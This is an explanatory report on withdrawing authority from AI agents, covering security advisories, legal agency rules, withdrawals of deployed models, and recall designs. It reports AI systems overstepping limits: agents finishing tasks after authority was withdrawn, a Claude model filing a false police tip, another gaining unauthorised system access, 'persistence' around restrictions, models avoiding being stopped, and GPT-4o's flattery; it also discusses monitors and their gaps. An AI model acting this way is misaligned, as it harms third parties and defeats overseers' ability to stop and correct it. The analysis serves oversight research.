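Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security advisories about three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed. Withdrawing approval faster would not have helped in the first 12, because there had been no change that anyone needed to report.

He also gave five AI models instructions that stated the authorisation rule and tested whether they would respect a withdrawal themselves. A timely notice of the withdrawal prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, and fewer by Qwen and Gemma models. Without a notice, all five mostly completed the task anyway, even when they could have looked up the change. The agents' compliance therefore depended on delivery of the notice, which can fail in the same way as delivery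 between a receiver and its gateways.

In tests, some models have acted to avoid being stopped. The off-switch game is about when an agent has reason to accept a stop, but a service can refuse an agent's requests without the agent's agreement.

Permissions can also outlast their purpose when nobody decides to end them. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that is adding a time limit to a program and, partway through, needs access to a second file. The paper's control system, PORTICO, grants access for that subtask, withdraws it when the subtask ends and refuses a later attempt to use the old permission. Revocation becomes routine and does not depend on anyone noticing misconduct or making a decision. However, someone must define when a subtask ends. Zhu and Wang also point out that an action the system allowed just before the subtask ended may still be under way, and needs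 another check before it takes effect.

An agent's memory can also keep an old permission in effect. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five systems that store facts and instructions for agents. Such systems often mark an outdated record as invalid but keep it for later reference. It stored a withdrawn policy together with its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and passed the results to an agent that had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. None of the five systems enforced the withdrawal in every case. Two always ranked the withdrawn policy above the current one, and agents using them chose the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Cancelling credentials would not solve this problem, because an agent with a valid credential could still follow a withdrawn instruction.

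### The legal effect of revocation

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that at common law a principal can end an agency by revoking the agent's authority. The principal normally does this by telling the agent. A principal who promised to keep the agent on for longer can still revoke the authority, but may have to pay damages for breaking the promise. The main exception is authority that protects the agent's own interest, such as a lender's power to sell property if a borrower does not repay.

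Telling the agent that its authority has been revoked does not necessarily protect the principal from what the agent does next. A supplier that has dealt with the agent before and has no reason to know about the revocation can usually still hold the principal to a new order. Lawyers call this apparent authority. It ends when the supplier can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised, so a careful principal also tells the people the agent deals with. The woman who revoked her nephew's power of attorney had to tell the bank for much the same reason.

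These rules apply to agents who are legal persons, which software is not. Courts can still hold a business responsible for its software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. If courts apply the rules on apparent authority by analogy, a company could owe money for orders its agent placed after the issuer cancelled the agent's credential but before the supplier's system received notice.

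Blycha and colleagues describe this risk for a government department that closes a programme while its agents keep acting. The later acts may still bind the department or cause harm, and the department has to show when it tried to stop the agents. They propose a public register of agents. Revoking an entry would invalidate every credential that derives from it, other parties' systems would refuse those credentials, and a log would record the time between the legal end of the agent's authority and the moment it actually stopped. They list testing the register as future work. It would protect the department only in dealings with parties that consult it.

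Parties other than the principal may also be able to end an agent's access. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, consider an agent that works inside its user's account on a shopping or social media platform. They think the user should always be able to revoke the agent's access, but ask whether the platform should be able to block an agent that the user wants to keep. In their economic model, letting the platform block agents freely discourages people from investing in useful ones, but leaving the decision entirely to the user exposes other people to some of the risks. They favour protecting certified agents from arbitrary exclusion and letting platforms block the rest.

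A principal with full legal and technical power to stop an agent may still hesitate. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar whose work Blycha and colleagues discuss, points out that stopping an agent can be costly. Suppose a purchasing agent wastes £400 a week and has ten weeks of work left, but stopping it would cost £5,000 in abandoned orders and setting up a replacement. Revoking its authority now would prevent £4,000 of waste, so the company would lose £1,000 by doing it. This cost gives the agent some protection from removal, as the nephew's knowledge of the bills did for him. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends that organisations transfer or properly close down whatever an agent holds when they remove it. A company that arranged this in advance could afford to dismiss an agent for smaller faults.

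## Withdrawals and restrictions of deployed AI systems

In 2025 and 2026, one AI company and two departments of the US government tried to take AI models away from people who were using them. People disputed who had the right to decide and what would replace the models, but the models themselves did not resist.

### The export order of June 2026

Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, the most advanced model from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials on 12 June 2026 that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails. As one of Anthropic's largest investors, Amazon knew the company well, but it also sold competing models.

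Anthropic reported in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received an order at 5:21 that afternoon to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic now needed a licence to export the models or to let any foreign person use them, including its own foreign employees.

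The letter restricted some users' access to the models but did not forbid Americans to use them. Anthropic disabled the models for everybody, saying this was the only way to comply in time. It also said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export law as the most likely legal basis. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers, but never one this broad. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that there had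 been no interagency review and none was required.

Anthropic complied but objected. It said the technique it had seen found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

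Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, but the government did not share its evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether the withdrawal was warranted. Soviet law at least required anyone who proposed a recall to tell the deputy why.

The Commerce Department first let Anthropic release the models to specific trusted partners, then lifted the controls on 30 June. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Anthropic had restored access worldwide by 1 July. Until then, customers could use Anthropic's other models, which the order did not cover, or go to a competitor.

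Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on the release of future models and report malicious activity. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the think tank AEI, says the department "strong-armed" the company into changing its safety protocols. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. The public record is consistent with two accounts. Anthropic may have fixed a serious flaw, in which case the withdrawal achieved its purpose in 18 days. Or the flaw may have been minor all along, in which case the government took away a useful product and gave it back in return for cooperation on later ones.

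The order also seems to have affected OpenAI, which never received it. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

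The order may have worked as a deterrent, as a recall can, but developers can only avoid conduct they know the government objects to. The administration reportedly finished a framework for advanced models in August without publishing it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as unknown. A developer who doesn't know whether the framework covers its model has good reason to ask for permission every time.

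### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. So many paying customers objected that it reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

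These users could not vote on the withdrawal, though they could cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. The withdrawal failed at replacement, one of the five steps, because the people who relied on the old model did not accept the newer one as a substitute, even though it was available from the first day.

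On 29 January 2026, OpenAI again announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT, this time with 15 days' notice. It said that its newer models had improved and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The model left ChatGPT on 13 February and did not return. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions.

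The 0.1 per cent figure may understate how many people minded the withdrawal. If it is a share of all users, it includes free users, who could not have chosen GPT-4o after August, so the share among people who had the choice must have been higher. With hundreds of millions of users, even 0.1 per cent is hundreds of thousands of people.

Some of them had grown attached to the model, which The Decoder describes as known for a people-pleasing style. This complicates the case for letting users decide when an AI system should be withdrawn, because flattery is arguably a fault but may also lead users to fight to keep the system. Electors can also grow fond of a bad deputy, though they don't usually talk to the deputy every day, as users may with an AI system.

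### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The US Defense Department and Anthropic disputed the terms for using Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In February 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

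The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. Moving the work to a new supplier takes much longer than signing a contract. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed up to six months for the changeover, and Anthropic was to keep providing the service during that period even though it had lost the right to do so.

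Anthropic went to court, an option that would have been of no use to GPT-4o's users. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

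The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Yet in June the Commerce Department had relied on the company's control over its models to get them switched off. A general who depends on a model has reason to worry that its developer can change or withdraw it, while an official who thinks the model is dangerous wants the developer to have that power. When several parties have some control over one system, each would probably like to be the only one that can stop it.

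The dispute also makes the June order harder to judge. Just Security reports speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of the dispute. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June restrictions may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have imposed them, but sees little reason to give the current administration the benefit of the doubt.

### What a few cases can show

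| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 | Claude at the Pentagon, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed a reason | Researchers, through Amazon's chief executive | OpenAI, which had a newer model | OpenAI, from usage figures | Defense Department, in a contract dispute |
| Who initiated | Commerce Department | OpenAI | OpenAI | Defense Department |
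| Who decided | Commerce Secretary | OpenAI | OpenAI | Defense Department, with review by the courts |
| Time allowed | Same day | None | 15 days | Up to six months |
| Replacement | Anthropic's other models and competitors' | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | OpenAI's models |
| Did it hold? | Lifted after 18 days | Reversed within 24 hours | Yes, in ChatGPT | In force in mid-November |

The June order is a single case, but it is enough to show that a developer can cut off a very large number of customers on the day it is told to, at least when the model runs on computers the developer controls. It does not show this for models that anyone can download, because the copies run on other people's machines.

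The four decisions in the table, two of which did not last, cannot show how often warranted withdrawals succeed in general. Newspapers report the loss of a famous model but not a company quietly shutting down its purchasing agent, and nobody keeps a list of systems that people wanted to stop but never tried to. Two of the three disputes also involved the same company and the same administration, so they are hardly independent.

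Public evidence does not show that any of these withdrawals was a response to serious harm, so they are a poor test of what would happen if a widely used system were hurting people and its developer wanted to keep it running.

Users did not initiate or decide any of the four withdrawals. They influenced one outcome by getting GPT-4o restored. Four cases are too few to prove that users could never remove a system, but it is unclear how they could have done so without the developer or the government.

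### How long it took to notice

These withdrawals began with somebody who already had a reason to act. Anthropic's own tests show how long it can take to find one.

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was assigned to generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company shut down the testing process, added a validation step for future tests and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

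The tip never reached investigators because it was marked as spam on the website. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic wrote that this and the other cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right about the tip, but the damage was limited by the police's safeguards, which Anthropic did not control.

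Some of the other cases involved websites of federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around restrictions instead of stopping when it could not complete a task. A cancelled permission is also a restriction, so an agent with this habit may keep trying to finish a task after its principal has withdrawn its authority.

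A more serious incident, in January 2026, took about seven months to find. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company missed it. A misconfiguration had connected some tests to the internet, although Claude's instructions described them as simulations without internet access. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests where it believed this could have happened, and found three incidents.

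The search had missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Anthropic found them in August while assembling records to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The incident was therefore found partly because an outside organisation was going to see the records.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Using a model was probably unavoidable, since no human team could read 9.2 million transcripts in a reasonable time. But a Claude model that reviews other Claude models' work may overlook the same things they do.

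The company also tried to shorten the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, describes an automatic check that runs while a model is working. If the model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Noticing the problem, deciding to stop the model and carrying out that decision then take moments. But the check can only stop what it recognises. The Philadelphia test involved real websites by design, so a false statement on an ordinary form might not have triggered it.

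Anthropic also paused some training after the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), though neither it nor OpenAI stopped developing new models. In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring measures reliably caught such behaviour. This protects outsiders even when nobody notices a problem, but the tests reveal less about how a model behaves on the real internet, where customers will use it.

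METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to alignment training and to safeguards such as monitoring.

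METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even if the risk was low in July, this judgment is worrying because more capable models will weaken METR's main reason for calling the risk low. People will then depend more on the monitoring to know when to intervene.

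### Who may have a system stopped

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an essay against the June order, criticizes the "total lack of rules" about how a government may turn off such a model. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It names two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

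Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) covers high-risk systems, which include many that sort job applicants or decide who gets welfare benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and bring them to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

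The employer or the welfare office therefore controls the stop button. Under other articles, a rejected applicant can complain to a supervisory authority and, in many cases, ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision. The authority can order the provider to fix the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. "Recall" here has its consumer-product meaning and covers returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. The nearest European equivalent of the June order is the European Commission's power to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines for refusing.

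Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under that timetable, no provider has to supply a stop button yet. Once the article applies, it still will not cover an agent that only sorts its owner's mail. A stop button is also of little use to an overseer who learns of a problem after 72 days.

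On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and quoted warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

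The nonprofits could sue without being principals of any of these systems and without first persuading a developer or a government department to act. But the suit targets models that do not exist yet, so winning it might not take any deployed system out of use. It also relies on California's unfair competition law, which was written for other purposes. Private plaintiffs under that law generally have to show that they have already lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm they fear most has not happened.

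## Which recall rules could be applied to AI agents

A right of recall would make sense for AI agents if five things were true of them:

1. An AI agent holds authority on someone else's behalf, as a delegate does.
2. The people it affects can tell whether it is doing its job properly.
3. They can act together to remove it.
4. Removing it ends its authority.
5. Someone or something else can take over the work.

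Each of these holds for some agents and is doubtful for others.

### Where the analogy holds

Ibrahim and Li model an agent's authority on delegation in contract law, where a delegator assigns a duty, a delegate performs it, and an obligee is entitled to the result. When a city uses an agent to decide on benefits, the city is the delegator and the residents are obligees. Being owed a service doesn't normally give people the right to dismiss whoever provides it, so residents can claim a right to recall the agent only because the city acts in their name. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) leaves open whose consent should govern for bystanders without that claim.

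Judging an agent's conduct may be harder. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that societies can delegate power to central banks and courts because the public or its legislature can monitor them, assess them and take the power back. It argues that this oversight would fail if an agent understood its principals far better than they understood it. The paper is about a future superintelligent authority, but a benefits agent poses a more ordinary difficulty, since each resident sees only one case and can't tell whether a refusal was a one-off mistake, part of a pattern or correct.

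Someone therefore has to put the cases together. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose that people affected by an AI system report problems to an administrator, who acts when the reports form a pattern. The American system for reporting side effects of vaccines already works this way. It looks for problems that people report more often than usual, so they can contribute without understanding how the vaccine works.

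Informal complaints sometimes have the same effect. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o about a week after users began complaining that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicines. Dai and colleagues think it helped that the examples were easy to share. Reddit users were also describing delusions that had built up over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, but their reports did not get as decisive a response at the time. A complaint about a wrongly refused housing claim is also unlikely to spread widely.

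People also have to use their rights. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, describe Habermolt, a public platform they built in 2026 where AI agents interview people and then deliberate for them. Users could at any time correct what their agent had said, and the platform would immediately recalculate the group's conclusion. Getting users to come back proved at least as hard as representing their views, even though the platform emailed them the position they were most likely to dislike. People who have lost their benefits have a much better reason to return, but they may be ill, busy or afraid.

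Whether removal ends an agent's authority depends on the services that accept its requests and on any other delegations it holds. Timing also matters because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, revoking access can't take back information someone has already received. If a benefits agent has told a landlord that a tenant is under investigation for fraud, the landlord will still know this after the agent is removed.

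An AI agent is easiest to replace while the old way of working survives. South Korea rolled back a learning programme because its AI textbooks contained factual errors and posed privacy risks, according to the Global Policy Briefs on AI Initiative's *Governing with AI*. A school that still has ordinary textbooks can return to them more quickly than a welfare office can replace caseworkers it dismissed three years ago.

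### How an agent differs from a deputy

An AI agent is in some ways much easier to remove than an elected deputy. It has no legal claim to office, so its operator can suspend it on suspicion without treating it unfairly. Reviewers can then run it on old cases to see what it would have decided, and restore it unchanged if the complaint is wrong. A deputy suspended for a month on a false charge loses a month of the term, and the constituency loses its representative for that time. It therefore makes sense to suspend an agent before holding the vote, provided that someone can do its work in the meantime.

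In other ways an agent is harder to remove. An operator could withdraw it and start the same model with the same instructions under another name, so a recall has to cover the model, the instructions and the powers together. An agent that decides 500 cases a day would decide 15,000 more during a recall that takes 30 days. The agent may also become harder to replace each year as the people who used to do the work retire or forget how to do it.

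The threat of recall would also have to work differently for AI agents. Marx and Lenin expected a deputy to behave well for fear of losing the post. An AI agent may not respond to threats, but a company that could lose a city contract has a similar reason to check its agent.

### One user, or a whole city

The user of a personal assistant needs a working off switch, and recall adds little to it. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) rate such assistants a poor fit for collective control because they have only one principal. Zhang and Xu say that withdrawing permission should cancel the agent's credentials, stop its pending actions and trigger data deletion where applicable, while leaving the user's own account open.

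Automatic expiry is still useful here because a user may forget that an agent exists. A readable record of what the agent is doing is also useful. Approving every action instead wears people out. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that a person with dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day will start approving requests by reflex, which makes the approvals worthless.

A public AI agent that affects thousands of people raises all the problems that recall was meant to solve. No single resident should be able to switch it off for everyone, and the official who can switch it off may be the one who bought it. Existing oversight may not help much. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, found that public bodies rely on separate compliance units and occasional approvals, while agents need continuous supervision.

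### Existing proposals

In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on each piece of legislation according to its owner's views. Owners could decide how much freedom to give their agents and step in at any time. Each agent would be close to the delegate that Marx wanted, but with only one elector. Owners would control only their own agents, however. Lavi's most pressing worry is that setting up the system would require central organisation by leaders willing to give up power afterwards, which makes the idea "speculative" or even "paradoxical". Lavi also worries about populism and about the agents being manipulated through the news they read.

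People may not want an AI agent to represent them if they can speak for themselves. In an experiment with 746 people on how to divide an AI safety budget, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) found that participants preferred being represented by an agent to giving their views to a single AI system that reasoned alone. They liked taking part in the discussion directly even more.

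Chandra and colleagues come closer to a recall. In their design, an agent's permission to run lasts for a fixed period. Before each period, verified people spend a special currency on either authorising the agent or halting it. The strength of each side is

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₘ)²

where each *c* is one person's contribution. Five supporters who spend 4 each have a strength of 100, while one opponent who spends 36 has a strength of 36, so the agent runs even though the opponent spent more than all the supporters together. The support must also pass a minimum level and exceed the opposition by a set margin, which is at least as large for starting an agent as for continuing one. If the agent passes, its computer chips receive a licence with a budget and an expiry date. A separate safety limit overrides the result.

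Harmed people don't have to persuade anyone to hold a vote, because one is held every period. But the formula favours broad support, and faults in public services often hurt a minority. Suppose 950 satisfied residents spend 1 each and 50 wrongly refused residents spend 100 each. The satisfied side has a strength of 902,500 and the refused side 250,000, so the agent keeps operating. If a review confirmed the harm, the operator would pay compensation out of a deposit, but only to people who had backed a halt. Chandra and colleagues rate agents that handle benefits a "medium" fit, in part because the agents' effects are only partly reversible.

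Zhang and Xu leave authorising and revoking an agent to the account holder. Certification, logs and liability rules protect third parties, and a platform may temporarily suspend an agent in an emergency. Complaints from third parties can lead to stricter standards, but third parties can't start a revocation themselves.

Another approach requires several people to approve what an agent does. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), an agent that has stopped and can't recover by itself restarts only if enough registered people sign. If five of seven signatures are required, any three people can keep it off by refusing. In a simulation with one registered signer, the agent halted 3,812 times. It recovered automatically in 2,012 cases, and a signed decision settled the other 1,800. Under the default settings, a preset rule made all 1,800 decisions, and each was to resume.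 The signatures therefore showed who was responsible, but not that anyone had thought about the case.

*SARC* (2026) requires the authority of every relevant principal by default, but lets some actions proceed with the authority of only one. If a residents' representative's authority were required, that representative alone could stop an agent. Neither paper proposes giving affected people that power.

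| Proposal | Who can start a removal or halt | Can affected people start it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lavi | Each citizen, for his or her own agent | Yes, but not for the system as a whole |
| Chandra and colleagues | Verified stakeholders, each period | Yes, if they count as stakeholders and have currency to spend |
| Zhang and Xu | The account holder, or the platform in an emergency | Only if they hold the account |
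| *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* | An automatic monitor, after which registered people decide on a restart | Only if someone registers them |

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks public control over AI decisions from 0 to 5. At level 4, an organisation commits in advance to a binding public process that starts automatically when a certain condition is met. That condition could be a residents' petition, and the operator could not then refuse the process.

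The other idea needs no petition. A later essay on ZNetwork proposes legislatures in which voters can withdraw their votes, much as in LiquidFeedback, so that each legislator loses power with every voter who leaves. A city could similarly let residents move their own cases from the agent to a human caseworker. This would protect a minority without requiring it to convince the majority. It works only where the agent decides each person's case separately, so it would suit decisions about benefits better than control of traffic lights.

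An agent could also operate without lasting authority. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an agent has to collect signed evidence from independent sources before each controlled action. For example, a benefits agent might need proof of a claimant's income and proof that the claimant had received a warning before it could stop a payment. There would be less authority to recall, but someone would still have to decide what evidence was enough.

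### Rules drawn from the Soviet failures

| What went wrong in the Soviet system | Rule for a public AI agent | How the rule could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of a Russian town could not start a recall on their own | Residents start one by petition, for any reason and without official approval | The city sets the threshold too high |
| Electors voted by a show of hands | The vote is secret, and only the organiser sees who signed the petition | Someone leaks the names, as in Venezuela |
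| Executive committees handled the recall of their own members | A body independent of the operator runs the recall to fixed deadlines | The city appoints the operator's friends to it |
| Deputies' reports gave totals that hid what had happened to each request | Residents see the reasons for decisions in their own cases, and independent reviewers see all the records | Nobody has time to read them |
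| Officials stayed on after losing elections | The agent's credentials expire unless the independent body renews them | Renewal becomes a formality |
| The party approved the successor | The city keeps a replacement that it has tested and that the operator does not control | Staff lose their skills between tests |

Automatic expiry may work better for software than it did for people. In 1918 a village chairman could use a revolver to keep his post after his soviet's term had run out, but an agent can't keep using an expired credential if the payment system refuses its requests. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests a slower version for public bodies, which would evaluate a system after about three years and possibly abolish it if the results disappoint. That seems too long to be the only safeguard for an agent that can stop someone's income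 immediately.

Residents need to be able to recall an AI agent for any reason because an official review may leave out their main objection. Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined the official documents and found that objections to having the system at all dropped out before public participation began. A later evaluation measured the tool's accuracy and racial disparities, but those measures could not show whether treating poverty as a sign of risk was itself harmful. A recall that required proof of a technical fault would exclude the same question.

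### A hypothetical benefits agent

Suppose a city uses an agent to decide benefit claims for 100,000 residents. The city and all the numbers here are invented. The agent makes 500 decisions a day and can approve, reduce or stop a payment. Three rules apply:

- **Petition.** If enough residents sign within 60 days, the agent leaves service for 30 days. An independent body then holds a secret vote on whether to bring it back.
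- **Immediate suspension.** If reports of wrong decisions rise well above their usual level, the agent stops at once and reviewers examine a sample of cases. Existing payments continue in the meantime.
- **Human fallback.** The city employs 15 caseworkers who each decide 10 cases a day, and can call in 35 trained temporary workers at an extra cost of £10,000 a day. Together they can do all of the agent's work. They take over for one day every month to make sure that they still can.

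The petition threshold has to separate ordinary grumbling from a real fault. Suppose a sound agent attracts 1,000 signatures in a typical 60-day period, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 500. A faulty agent wrongly stops 40 people's payments a day, at a cost of £500 each, and attracts 100 signatures a day. There is a one in ten chance of a fault in any period. Removing a sound agent for 30 days wastes £300,000 on temporary staff. The expected cost of a threshold of *T* signatures is then

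C(T) = 0.9 × p(T) × £300,000 + 0.1 × (T/100) × £20,000

where *p(T)* is the chance that a sound agent attracts *T* signatures anyway. The first part is the cost of wrongful removal and the second is the cost of delay.

| Signatures required | Chance of removing a sound agent | Days before a faulty agent stops | Expected cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 50% | 10 | £155,000 |
| 1,500 (1.5%) | 16% | 15 | £73,000 |
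| 2,000 (2%) | 2.3% | 20 | £46,000 |
| 2,500 (2.5%) | 0.1% | 25 | £50,000 |
| 5,000 (5%) | Almost none | 50 | £100,000 |
| 10,000 (10%) | Almost none | Petition fails | £120,000 |

Of these thresholds, 2,000 signatures is the easiest to reach. Requiring signatures from 25 per cent of residents, as Peru did, would take 250 days if the petition could stay open that long, and by then the agent would have wrongly stopped 10,000 people's payments.

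The best threshold also depends on the fallback. If the city had no trained staff and a wrongful removal cost £1.5 million, a threshold of 2,000 would cost about £71,000 per period and one of 2,500 would cost about £52,000. A city that neglects its fallback therefore has a reason to make recall harder, which leaves residents with a faulty agent for longer.

The weakest assumption is that 100 people a day would sign. A city-wide petition is a poor way to protect a small group that few others notice. Only 40 people a day lose money, so most signatures would have to come from relatives, neighbours and campaigners. If 25 people a day signed, a petition would have 1,500 signatures after 60 days and miss the threshold of 2,000.

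The suspension rule can protect such a group because an unusual number of reports triggers it, even if they come from a small share of the population. Suppose the city normally receives 20 reports of wrong decisions a day, or 140 a week, and suspends the agent when the weekly total reaches 176. If reports arrive independently, this would cause a false alarm about once in ten years. If a quarter of the 40 people wronged each day report it, the weekly total rises to about 210, and the city has about a 99 per cent chance of stopping the agent after the first full week. About 280 people would have lost payments by then, compared with 800 under the 2,000-signature petition.

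Dai and colleagues warn that some groups report problems less often than others. If the fault affected people who rarely complain and only one in twenty of them reported it, the weekly total would be about 154. The chance of a suspension would then be about 4 per cent a week, so the fault could easily last for months. The city would also need to check a random sample of decisions, because sampling doesn't depend on complaints.

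### Objections and replies

One objection is that Soviet recall failed because a single party controlled the candidates, the press and the police. A city with courts and competing parties has none of these problems, so it may have nothing to learn about AI from the Soviet record.

This is largely right about how often recall would fail, and the tiny Soviet recall rate is not a reliable forecast for a benefits agent. But several of the faults also appeared under competitive elections. British voters can't start a recall themselves, and Venezuelans lost pay after their signatures became public. The operator of an AI agent may also control the records, the stop button and the only working replacement, which would give it a small monopoly even in a democracy. The Soviet cases can reveal weak points in a design, but they can't show that the rules in the table would fix them. The evidence for those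 rules is mostly indirect.

Another objection is that voters are badly placed to diagnose software problems. They may blame an agent for a benefit cut that the city council ordered, or keep a pleasant agent that makes serious mistakes. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) offers an alternative that relies on experts. A high-risk system would need a certificate, which regulators could suspend after an incident or if the system changed beyond its approved scope.

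Experts should handle technical faults, and in the example reviewers look at the cases before anybody votes. Experts are less suited to deciding whether a city should let software stop people's benefits at all, as Allegheny County's experience suggests. Residents could vote on that question without having to find the bug. If a mass vote seems too crude, a randomly chosen group of residents could hear evidence and then decide, which is the kind of process Ovadya and colleagues mostly have in mind. Low and Duys note that such assemblies are slow and expensive, so a city could hardly hold one for every fault.

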